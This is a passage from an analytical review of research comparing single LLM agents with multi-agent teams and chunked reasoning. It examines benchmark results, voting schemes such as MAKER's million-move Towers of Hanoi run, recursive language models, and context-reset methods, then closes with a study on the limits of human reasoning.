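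Tran and Kiela conclude that one agent explores too little, while several explore too much and lose track of the question. The evidence that several agents lose track is good, but the evidence that one agent explores too little comes mostly from Gemini, whose team wrote about twice as much as the single agent. With Qwen, both systems wrote similar amounts, and on the questions that only the team got right, they mentioned similar numbers of entities (9.9 and 9.3). The team may therefore have explored more because it wrote more.

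Tran and Kiela tested whether damaging the context would let the team match the single agent. They had Qwen write out its reasoning on MuSiQue questions, damaged that text, and had the model answer from the damaged version. The single agent still did better when they masked 30 per cent of the words or replaced them with random ones, but at 70 per cent the sequential team did better. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences never gave the team a clear lead.

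So a reversal is possible, but text that is 70 per cent random words is a poor imitation of a long context. This test damaged the model's own reasoning, whereas in a long task the text usually stays intact and the model fails to use it well. The ledger experiment is better evidence of when that failure makes handoffs worthwhile.

### Six kinds of work with tools

Kim and colleagues compared one agent with four team designs on tasks that require tools. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a benchmark, a design and one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. A centralised team has an orchestrator agent that assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its members also send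 some messages directly to one another.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
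| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8 per cent on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read regulatory news, another can study company filings and a third can assess the effect on operations, and the orchestrator needs only their findings. The single agent did these searches one after another and often searched too narrowly. By contrast, building a diorite wall in PlanCraft takes three actions: looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and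 every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did necessary work.

It's unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of iterations and the total reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But they also report that teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent, and describe those multiples as differences in token budget. If the teams did use more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence in favour of a single agent. The gain on financial analysis would be harder to interpret, because centralised teams took 3.8 times as many turns on average and a single agent might also have benefited from a longer search.

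### How far the 45 per cent rule can be trusted

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. They get this threshold from a regression in which the effect of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

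The threshold is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the other coefficient held fixed, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it. The interaction between team size and the single agent's score is also no longer a confirmed effect once the analysis allows for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

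Still, the rule was right for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench. Each success rate in those pairings came from only 20 tasks, with an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way, so some of the matches may be luck. WorkBench doesn't fit the rule, since a decentralised team did slightly better than one agent even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time.

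The full regression explains only 37 per cent of the variation in scores on configurations it hasn't seen (*R*² = 0.373). A simpler version, using just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 per cent, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinated added very little. Each benchmark also has a different number of tools, which makes the effect of having more tools hard to separate from other differences between the benchmarks.

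Yet the regression picked the best of the five designs for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for a version that used only model ability. This is compatible with the low *R*² because choosing a design requires only the right ranking, which the regression can produce even when its predicted scores are inaccurate. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the result is evidence that the method works for new combinations on familiar tasks. The success rate would probably be lower on an unfamiliar task.

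The study's error amplification figures are also easy to misread. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by only 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in each run, of how much extra work coordination failures created. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on performance in the regression.

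An orchestrator's checks may still be valuable. Centralised teams failed to use something already established in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for the baseline. The orchestrator seems to have caught more of these omissions than the handoffs created, although we might expect handoffs to make them more common.

### A split designed by people

Kim and colleagues did not build their team designs for particular tasks. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could design better teams automatically. They compared each of six frameworks that do this with a majority vote among five attempts by a single model, on science questions, advanced mathematics, software bugs and web research. The frameworks usually did no better than the vote, and some cost about ten times as much. The main exception to this pattern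 was advanced mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These tasks may have been unsuitable for teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues created 588 problems that should suit them very well. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices for several companies, along with the trades of several investors. The system has to find when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, then identify which investor could have done so first or last. Each investor needs only a few of the prices, and the result for each can be a single date.

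People then designed a team of agents for this task. One agent turns the problem into a structured form. For each investor, a second agent extracts the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. An ordinary Python program assigns the work, runs the investors in parallel and compares the results. This design used about as much computation as the five-attempt vote.

| Model | Five-attempt vote | Team designed by people | Largest significant gain from an automated framework |
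|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% | 6.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | No gain | None |

GPT-4o made so many mistakes retrieving prices and calculating that dividing the work better didn't help. The automated frameworks' gains were small, and the three that were statistically significant cost between 1.9 and 5 times as much as the vote.

The jump to 96.5 per cent is the strongest result for decomposition in these experiments, but the design both gave each agent a small, relevant context and moved the coordination and the final comparison into ordinary code. The vote used no such code. A single agent that could write and run Python might have closed some of the gap, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from splitting the context.

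Jwalapuram and colleagues found that many of the automated teams weren't dividing the work at all. The frameworks mostly reproduced voting, at a higher price. Half of the 14 final designs from one framework, AFlow, ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another, DyLAN, agents running on GPT-5 agreed immediately more than 90 per cent of the time. Giving DyLAN's agents specialist roles led to slightly lower accuracy than calling them all assistants (53.4 against 54.4 per cent).

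Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, got a similar result with a small 7-billion-parameter model. One automatic search improved the instructions for a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, and another, limited to the same number of model calls, improved those for a single agent. On 134 household tasks in a text game, the team completed 103 and the single agent 101, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The team's search had left the planner and critic with empty instructions, and neither changed what the executor did. When the team's search was allowed two to three times as many calls, the two systems tied.

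### Folding several agents into one

If a team's roles are useful but its messages add too much overhead, one agent could perform all the roles in a single context. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested this by turning each role into a skill, a named set of instructions that the agent can choose to follow. A team with a decomposer, a solver and a verifier becomes one model call that writes a section for each role, which keeps the task broken into steps but removes the handoffs between agents.

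With GPT-4o-mini, the folded system used 54 per cent fewer tokens on average and took about half as long. Its accuracy fell from 94 to 92 per cent on school mathematics and rose from 84 to 88 per cent on questions that combine several facts. Both systems scored 100 per cent on programming, but that test only checked whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it was correct. These results suggest that much of a pipeline's extra computation comes from sending the same material to several agents.

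Li argues that a team can be folded without changing its behaviour only if its agents can take turns without losing information, all see the same history, and all use the same model. A pipeline or a writer working with a critic can meet these conditions, but a debate can't, because the debaters have opposing objectives. Independent attempts can't either, because an agent that has read its first attempt is no longer making a fresh second one.

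A large skill library creates another problem, because the agent has to choose the right skill. Li tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with libraries of 5 to 200 skills. Both chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20 per cent of the time with 200. For a library of *N* skills, accuracy roughly followed the curve

α / (1 + (*N*/κ)^γ)

Here α is the accuracy with a small library, and κ is the library size at which accuracy has fallen by half. For GPT-4o, κ was 83.5 and γ was about 1.6. This curve falls fairly smoothly, from about 67 per cent at 50 skills to 42 per cent at 100, although Li describes the decline as a phase transition.

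The similarity of the skills mattered as well as their number. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When half of the 20 were near-duplicates of the others, such as one for adding numbers and one for averaging them, accuracy dropped by 18 to 30 points. Asking the model to choose a category first and then a skill within it helped with large libraries. A folded system may therefore need some modular structure again once it has enough skills.

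### Which tasks favour a split

Teams gained most clearly on tasks whose parts depend little on one another and return short results. The share-price problems and financial analysis are both like this, whereas each step in PlanCraft depends on the one before. A task's general difficulty predicts the gains much less well. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, meant to reflect how much later steps depend on earlier ones. Financial analysis scored 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, yet teams had their largest gain on financial analysis and their largest loss on PlanCraft. Divisibility explains this difference convincingly, but the explanation came after the results, and a designer would still have to judge a new task's divisibility by inspecting it.

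Comparisons between kinds of decomposition support the same conclusion. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods of dividing up tasks with GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics, the model scored 52.1 per cent when it worked through a plan in order and 48.0 per cent when it divided the plan into branches that can run in parallel. On a creative writing test built around five trivia questions, it scored 64.3 per cent with the branching plan and 49.6 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought. The branching plan used around four times as many tokens as methods that make a single call, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

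It also matters whether the evidence starts out split between agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five copies of a small Llama model to choose between four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six private criteria that favoured the right one. After debating, they chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. At least one copy left out a private criterion in 94 per cent of cases. A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. Stronger models might share their evidence more reliably, but there is little reason to risk splitting it if everything fits comfortably in one context.

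The model's ability also matters, although the studies disagree about how. Kim and colleagues report that teams help most when a single agent does badly. The share-price problems show the opposite pattern. GPT-5 was already above the 45 per cent threshold and gained 39.5 points, while GPT-4o was far below it and gained nothing. One explanation is that a well-designed split removes the difficulty of managing a large problem, but each agent must still be able to do its own part. A low score could come from either the size of the problem or an inability to do the parts. A designer can find out which by testing the model on a single piece, such as one investor's trades.

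### Evidence from newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Kim and colleagues report that the relative preferences between designs also held for frontier models they hadn't used to fit the regression. However, no equal-budget comparisons of one agent with several appear to have been published for late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The nearest available test is *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which uses GPT-5.5 and compares four ways of organising agents on 398 proofs from theoretical computer science, with equal limits on model calls. In one run, agents that discussed the whole problem without dividing it produced 60 proofs that an external checker accepted. Splitting the problem once at the start raised this to 73, and searching among many possible splits raised it to 77. Both splitting methods used more than twice as many input tokens and nearly four times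 as many output tokens as discussion without splitting.

Running the undivided method twice might have worked just as well. Two runs would use about 24 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per problem, less than a single run that splits the problem at the start. Five undivided runs solved 84 problems between them, so two would have solved between 60 and 84, a range that includes the results of both splitting methods.

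## Experiments that cut one chain of reasoning into pieces

Researchers who compare a team with a single agent usually change the prompts and roles along with the division of work. A cleaner way to study chunk size is to keep the model and task fixed and vary how much the model reasons before it starts again in a fresh context. The most extreme example is the system mentioned earlier that solves the Towers of Hanoi one move at a time.

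### A million moves without an error

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that. A very small error rate can cause this. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of its moves right has a 36 per cent chance of finishing a ten-disk puzzle and almost no chance of finishing one with 20.

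*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. MAKER asks the model for one move at a time, in separate calls. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collects several replies to the same prompt, counts each as a vote, and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. It then gives the new position to the next call. It discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and asks again.

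Suppose that a reply is right with probability *p*. In the worst case for voting, all the wrong replies agree with one another. The right answer's lead then rises by one with probability *p* and falls by one with probability 1 − *p*, like the winnings of a gambler who always bets the same amount. The chance that it gets *k* ahead before it falls *k* behind is 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). A task of *s* steps in chunks of *m* needs *s*/*m* of these votes, so the whole task succeeds with probability

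(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*/*m*)

With one-move chunks and *p* = 0.99, the ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99. If MAKER requires a lead of three votes, it picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 moves and has a 34 per cent chance of completing the puzzle. With a lead of four, it errs about once in 96 million moves, and its chance of completing the puzzle rises to 99 per cent. Each extra vote of lead allows a task 99 times as long at the same reliability, so the required lead *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*. A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, just above the minimum of four.

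### Why voting on longer chunks costs more

Voting becomes expensive when each reply covers many moves. Two replies count as votes for the same answer only if they agree on every move, and a reply to a chunk of *m* moves is entirely right with probability *p*^*m*. The expected cost of the whole task is therefore of order

*p*^(−*m*) *s* ln *s*

With *p* = 0.99 and the same *k*, chunks of ten moves cost about 9 per cent more than single moves. Chunks of 100 cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, because only 37 per cent of replies get every move right. With chunks of 1,000, about one reply in 23,000 gets every move right, and the cost is nearly 23,000 times that of single moves.

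The formula for success allows only one wrong answer to compete in each vote, although a ten-move chunk can go wrong in at least ten places. The formula therefore seems to favour large chunks, since a larger *m* means fewer votes. If we count a separate wrong answer for each place, the chance of success is about the same at every chunk size, and only the cost differs.

These numbers are a strong argument against voting on very long chunks, but a weak one for cutting them down to a single move. The formula assumes that a ten-move reply costs ten times as much as a one-move reply. But the model has to read the rules and the strategy again on every call, so moderately larger chunks might well be cheaper. Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle only with one move per call, so they calculated the exponential cost from their formula and haven't measured it.

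### The run itself

Meyerson and colleagues chose their model by testing several on random positions from the puzzle. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, and small models that answer without long reasoning made about as few errors as more advanced ones. Among the models available only as a paid service, gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest expected cost. About one in a thousand of its shorter replies was wrong, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success with *k* = 3. The run used at least three replies per move, for a total of more than three million calls.

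MAKER settled almost every move within the first few votes, but one took 18. The model received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top. In some replies for this move, it read one list from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2, and concluded that the only legal move was to put disk 13 on disk 14. The right answer eventually won, but if most replies had contained the same misreading, more votes would only have increased the wrong answer's lead.

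Discarding overly long or malformed replies reduces these shared mistakes. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were only around 90 per cent accurate. In one, the model treated moving a disk from underneath another as legal, then reasoned in circles until it ran out of tokens. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies and repaired malformed ones, and it fell when they discarded both. In Anchan and Sen's arithmetic pilot, by contrast, most of the malformed replies were correct. Discarding a correct reply wastes little work when it covers a single move, but would be much less attractive if the reply held an hour of work.

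### Execution and insight

The Towers of Hanoi is close to an ideal task for this method. Every prompt included the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The complete position fits in one line, so handing it from one step to the next adds almost no overhead. A programmer could also write the two rules as a few lines of code and solve the puzzle without a language model.

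Meyerson and colleagues accept these points. They distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and they test only execution. The run shows that a cheap model can follow a known procedure for a million steps if the system compares answers after each step. It doesn't show that a model could find the procedure, or that the steps of a task such as writing a legal brief have a single right answer to vote on.

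In a smaller experiment on long multiplication, the model also had to find the split. Some agents proposed ways to divide a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this up to a depth of five before combining the answers. As Meyerson and colleagues increased the number of votes, gpt-4.1-mini came to solve every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. But the single agent in the comparison used far less computation, because a full tree of that depth has at least 32 small problems, each attempted several times. The model has probably also seen many explanations of how to break up a multiplication.

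### Rewriting the question

Few tasks come with a ready-made strategy and a state that fits on one line, so a model usually has to select what to keep when it clears its context. One option is to turn the work done so far into an easier question.

In *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling*, Teng, Yu and colleagues (2025) use prompts alone to cut a chain of reasoning into pieces. Suppose the question is how old a film's director was when the film came out. The model lists the smaller questions and marks which depend on others. It can find the director and the release year straight away, but it needs the director's name before it can find the date of birth. The model then treats the name and the year as given and writes a new question, such as how old this person was in 1994. It drops the earlier reasoning and applies the same procedure to the new question. The number of rounds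 is at most the length of the longest chain of dependencies in the first list.

With gpt-4o-mini, this method scored 80.6 per cent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from different articles. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer. Two models that use long chains of thought scored lower, o3-mini by 3.4 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 10.6. The method depends on the new question having the same answer as the old one, which is not guaranteed, so the model also answers the original question and compares the results. Some of the gain may come from these extra attempts. HotpotQA questions are also short enough that there is little earlier reasoning to discard.

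Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. In their method, the model also divides a problem, but it solves the parts in separate contexts and merges the answers. Before each division, the model decides whether the problem is simple enough to solve directly. If one part depends on the answer to another, it refers to that other part by a label, and a scheduler makes sure the other part is solved first. The model doesn't see the history of the larger problems when it solves a part, so the part's description has to contain everything needed to solve it.

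They tested this with Llama 3 70B on lists of different lengths, with 100 problems for each length. To give the undivided method a similar amount of computation, they let it generate several chains of thought and choose the most consistent answer.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | List length at which splitting starts to win |
|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word | Same kind of task | Between 20 and 50 |
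| Join one letter from each word | Other kinds of task | Between 10 and 20 |
| Replace words with their lengths, then reverse the list | Other kinds of task | Between 5 and 7 |

Undivided reasoning did as well or better below these lengths. Anchan and Sen's model predicts this pattern, and this experiment included tasks on both sides of the crossover. The exact lengths mean less, because Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also changed the wording of the letter task between the two rows and used a different method for the undivided reasoning. Mistakes in the smallest parts often remained in the final answer, even though the merging prompt included an instruction to fix any that the model found.

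### Forgetting most of a chain of thought

A model can also reset without dividing the question. In the method of Aghajohari and colleagues, described at the beginning, the model keeps the question and the last few thousand tokens of its reasoning, and loses nearly everything before that. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer was right. The model is not told directly what to write before a reset, but it tends to miss the reward if it leaves out something important.

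With the same limit of 24,000 thinking tokens, the model that reset every 8,000 tokens scored slightly higher on competition mathematics than one trained on unbroken chains. It also kept improving when allowed to think for longer than in training, up to 128,000 tokens, whereas the other model levelled off at about its training length. A plausible reason is that the first model handles much the same kind of input in every chunk after the first, whether it is the third or the thirtieth, while a single chain of 100,000 tokens is far longer than any the other model was trained on.

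Most of the saving in computation comes at long lengths. Below about 32,000 tokens, resets can be slower than an unbroken chain because each chunk begins by rereading half of the previous one, though at 24,000 tokens a training step took 215 seconds with resets and 248.5 without. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens of thinking would take seven months on one Nvidia H100 processor with resets and 27 months without.

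Aghajohari and colleagues also varied the chunk size. Chunks of 4,000 tokens did almost as well as chunks of 8,000, but chunks of 2,000 were clearly worse throughout training. The best size seems to depend on training as well as on the task. Without special training, the much larger models GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B kept most of their accuracy with 16,000-token chunks and lost more with 8,000. The team lacked the resources to train models of that size, so it is unclear how far training would reduce the loss.

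Crosswords show the weakness of this approach, because a solver needs to remember every word already in the grid. The two larger models did about as well with resets as without on 7-by-7 puzzles, but resets made them worse on 14-by-14 puzzles, probably because the grid and the words already found can take up more text than a reset keeps. Forgetting earlier work often does less harm in a mathematical argument, because once a lemma is proved, the rest of the proof usually needs only its statement.

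Other methods replace the fixed cut with one that follows the structure of the work. InftyThink has the model summarise its reasoning after each round and continue from the summary, and *InftyThink+* (2026) adds reinforcement learning. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents context folding, in which an agent opens a branch for a subtask and returns to the main thread when it finishes. The software then removes the branch's steps from the context, so the main thread stays short. Training covers the main thread and its branches together, and it adds rewards during the task to guide when the agent branches and returns. Without these rewards, the agent would learn only from the final result, which is weak evidence of whether a particular branch was useful.

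### Keeping the input outside the context

These methods all delete text that the model might later need. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid much of that loss by storing the user's input in a programming environment. The main model sees only basic facts about the input, such as its length and its opening words. It then works in a loop:

- It writes Python code to search the input or cut it into slices.
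- The code can call further copies of a model on those slices and save their answers as variables.
- The main model sees a shortened version of what the code printed, and writes more code.
- The loop ends when the model stores a final answer.

Since the input stays available, the main model can go back to a passage it ignored earlier. A short program can also send each of 5,000 slices of the input to a separate model call, which an agent could hardly do if it had to write out each request in words.

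Zhang and colleagues tested this on four kinds of task. One asks about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens, and another is web research with 1,000 documents, or between 6 and 11 million tokens. The third, OOLONG, asks questions that require a judgement about nearly every line of a 131,000-token text. The fourth, OOLONG-Pairs, asks for all pairs of entries that meet some condition in a 32,000-token text. These are the scores with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls it makes:

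| System | Code | Web research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarise when the context is full | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

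GPT-5 alone got nothing right on web research because the documents didn't fit in its context. An ordinary coding agent (OpenCode, running GPT-5) did slightly better there than any of the recursive systems. On code, the agent came within two points of the best recursive system, which allowed up to two levels of calls and scored 66.0. Most of the gain on these two tasks therefore came from moving the input into a file. Further calls made a large difference only when the task required a judgement about every part of the text. OOLONG-Pairs resembles the case where every item must be related to every other, and a recursive system can handle it efficiently by using model calls to judge each entry once, then matching the entries in code.

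The recursive system with one level of calls cost 43 cents per question on OOLONG, compared with 14 cents for GPT-5 alone. On OOLONG-Pairs it cost 33 cents, compared with 16 cents. A few runs in which the model struggled cost far more than the rest. On web research the recursive system cost 99 cents on average, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75.

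More splitting could also lower accuracy. Qwen3-Coder scored 66 per cent on code without further calls, 56 per cent with one level of calls and 44 per cent with up to three. The model often made syntax errors in its programs, and each extra level created more programs that could fail.

The effect of a bad split is clearer on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent of them alone and 50.6 per cent in the recursive system, but the results varied widely by subject. The score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 per cent on chess, but fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to decompose the problems, the scores in mathematics and computer science rose to 32.0 and 46.0, and the overall score to 65.6. Access to Python probably explains part of the gain on chess,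 but it can't explain the fall in mathematics or the recovery with hints. These suggest that the model could solve the parts of a problem but often divided the problem into the wrong parts.

### Training a model to split

A little training improves these choices. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,000 successful runs by the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Although those runs came from tasks unrelated to the four tests, the small model's scores in the recursive system rose by a median of 28 per cent across the tests. Its runs were also more than three times as fast.

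In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) asked whether a model that learns to split short tasks can then handle long ones. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks during training but improved little on the long ones. In the recursive system, the score on long tasks rose roughly in step with the score on short ones.

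Their explanation is that splitting turns an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces. A model that has learned to cut 32,000 tokens into slices and label each one can use nearly the same program on 256,000 tokens, and no single call has to handle more text than before. With a harness that let the model write code but not call other models, it generalised about as well on problems that code alone could solve, such as following links in a network, but did much worse when each line needed a judgement. With a third harness, modelled on ordinary coding agents, the model sometimes learned habits that worked only on short inputs, such as reading a fixed portion of the data.

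For harder work, Zhang and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on artificial exercises that imitate the input to one call within a larger task. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9 per cent higher on average than the untrained version and used about half as many tokens. Both versions ran in the same recursive system, so the gain measures the effect of training, not of splitting the task. The result still matters for earlier comparisons, because nearly all of them used models that had not been trained to divide tasks.

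### What happens when tasks share a context

Resets can help even when the context is far from full. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, October 2026) gave models several unrelated questions in one prompt. Each model got only questions it had already answered correctly in three out of three separate attempts. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when ten questions shared a prompt, and open-weight models' accuracy fell more. The baseline accuracy, with one question per prompt, came from new attempts, so lucky answers during selection can't explain the drop.

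Most responses used less than a quarter of the available context. What changed was the amount of reasoning. If *T*(*k*) is the number of tokens a model spends on a question when *k* questions share the prompt, the typical pattern in the open-weight models was

*T*(*k*)/*T*(1) ≈ *k*^(−0.54)

With ten questions, each therefore gets about 29 per cent of the reasoning it would get alone. The exponent ranged from −0.04 to −0.88 across models and datasets, but all questions within a prompt lost roughly the same proportion of their reasoning. Models could still answer easy questions with less reasoning, but they often failed on questions that needed a lot of it. Sharing a prompt did not reduce accuracy on factual questions with one-word answers. When Li and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning early, accuracy again fell mainly on questions that needed long reasoning.

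Here the model stops thinking too early, which is a different problem from the attention tax as usually described, in which a model has trouble using a long text. The ledger agent instead wrote longer answers as its context grew, perhaps because its transactions arrived one at a time, whereas Li and colleagues presented all the questions at once. Further training might remove the early stopping, but in the one model family they followed through its training, reinforcement learning made accuracy more robust without changing how much the reasoning shrank.

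In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline and offered another explanation. They asked models to solve several unrelated competition problems in a row and scored only the last. Accuracy on that last problem fell in all five open-weight models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better when given four problems.

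Golikov and colleagues then measured attention in three of the smaller models as they solved the fourth problem. In the middle and later layers, between 10 and 16.5 per cent of it went to the three earlier problems and their solutions. They conclude that old reasoning interferes with new reasoning, and that models should be able to discard the old reasoning partway through a chain of thought.

The accuracy results support resets, but the attention figures are weak evidence for this explanation. If the four solutions were similar in length, the earlier ones made up most of the text, so the models already gave them little attention. Golikov and colleagues also don't show that the models were more likely to get a problem wrong when more of their attention was misplaced. The shrinking reasoning that Li and colleagues measured could have caused the same decline.

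Unrelated questions are also the easiest case for splitting, since nothing has to pass from one to the next. These two studies show that a shared context can do harm when it offers no benefit, but in a real project the later work often depends on the earlier work.

### Choosing the chunk size automatically

Software can already choose how many independent questions to ask together. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy each question loses in groups of 3, 6, 10 and 20. They then picked the group size for each question that best balanced accuracy against tokens saved, while keeping the average expected loss to half a percentage point or less. Compared with asking every question separately, this saved an average of 43 per cent of tokens across seven datasets without reducing accuracy. Random groups of six saved more tokens but lost about ten points of accuracy on the science questions.

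The method requires many trial runs on the same questions, so it is of little use when a user needs each answer only once. Li and colleagues therefore trained a simple predictor to estimate the loss from a question's wording. Using it saved 31 per cent of tokens on average, but only 9 per cent on the science questions. On those questions, Claude Opus 5 saved almost no tokens and its score fell by two points, though its predictor was trained on fewer trials than those for the other models. A given model loses points on a fairly stable set of questions, but the set differs so much between models that a new model would need new measurements.

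Cutting a chain of dependent steps is harder, because a bad boundary can lose information as well as waste tokens. MAKER's designers defined a step in advance and used trial runs only to choose the model and the size of the winning vote. Aghajohari and colleagues compared a few fixed chunk sizes. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues let the model decide when a problem was small enough, and the recursive systems let the model write its own program for splitting. GPT-5.2 gained 15 points on LongCoT-mini when given decomposition hints, which suggests that a model's own choice of how to split a problem can be far from the best available.

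Golikov and colleagues describe the best chunk size as an open question. They suspect that there is a limit to how much reasoning a model can do reliably in one context, and that this limit may grow with the number of parameters or layers. If so, a chunk size tuned for one model will be too small for its successor. A designer might be able to update it using Anchan and Sen's formula, but would have to remeasure both the handoff tax and the error curve, much more precisely than Anchan and Sen did.

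## How people and trained networks divide their own thinking

People can reason about only so much at once. To measure this limit, psychologists need problems that are hard to break into parts, because otherwise people can get around it by working on one part at a time. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others.

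Thirty academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading bar charts, saw charts of invented data and had to choose the wording that matched each one. For example, a chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on flavour. In a three-way interaction, how much the preference differs between flavours depends on a third factor, such as whether the cake has icing.

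Every variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed four bars, a three-way interaction eight and a four-way interaction sixteen. Halford and colleagues could therefore compare one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions that had the same total number of bars and about the same amount of information, but could be split in two. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that their confidence fell too. Halford warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task by ignoring some of the variables, and so make the wrong decision.

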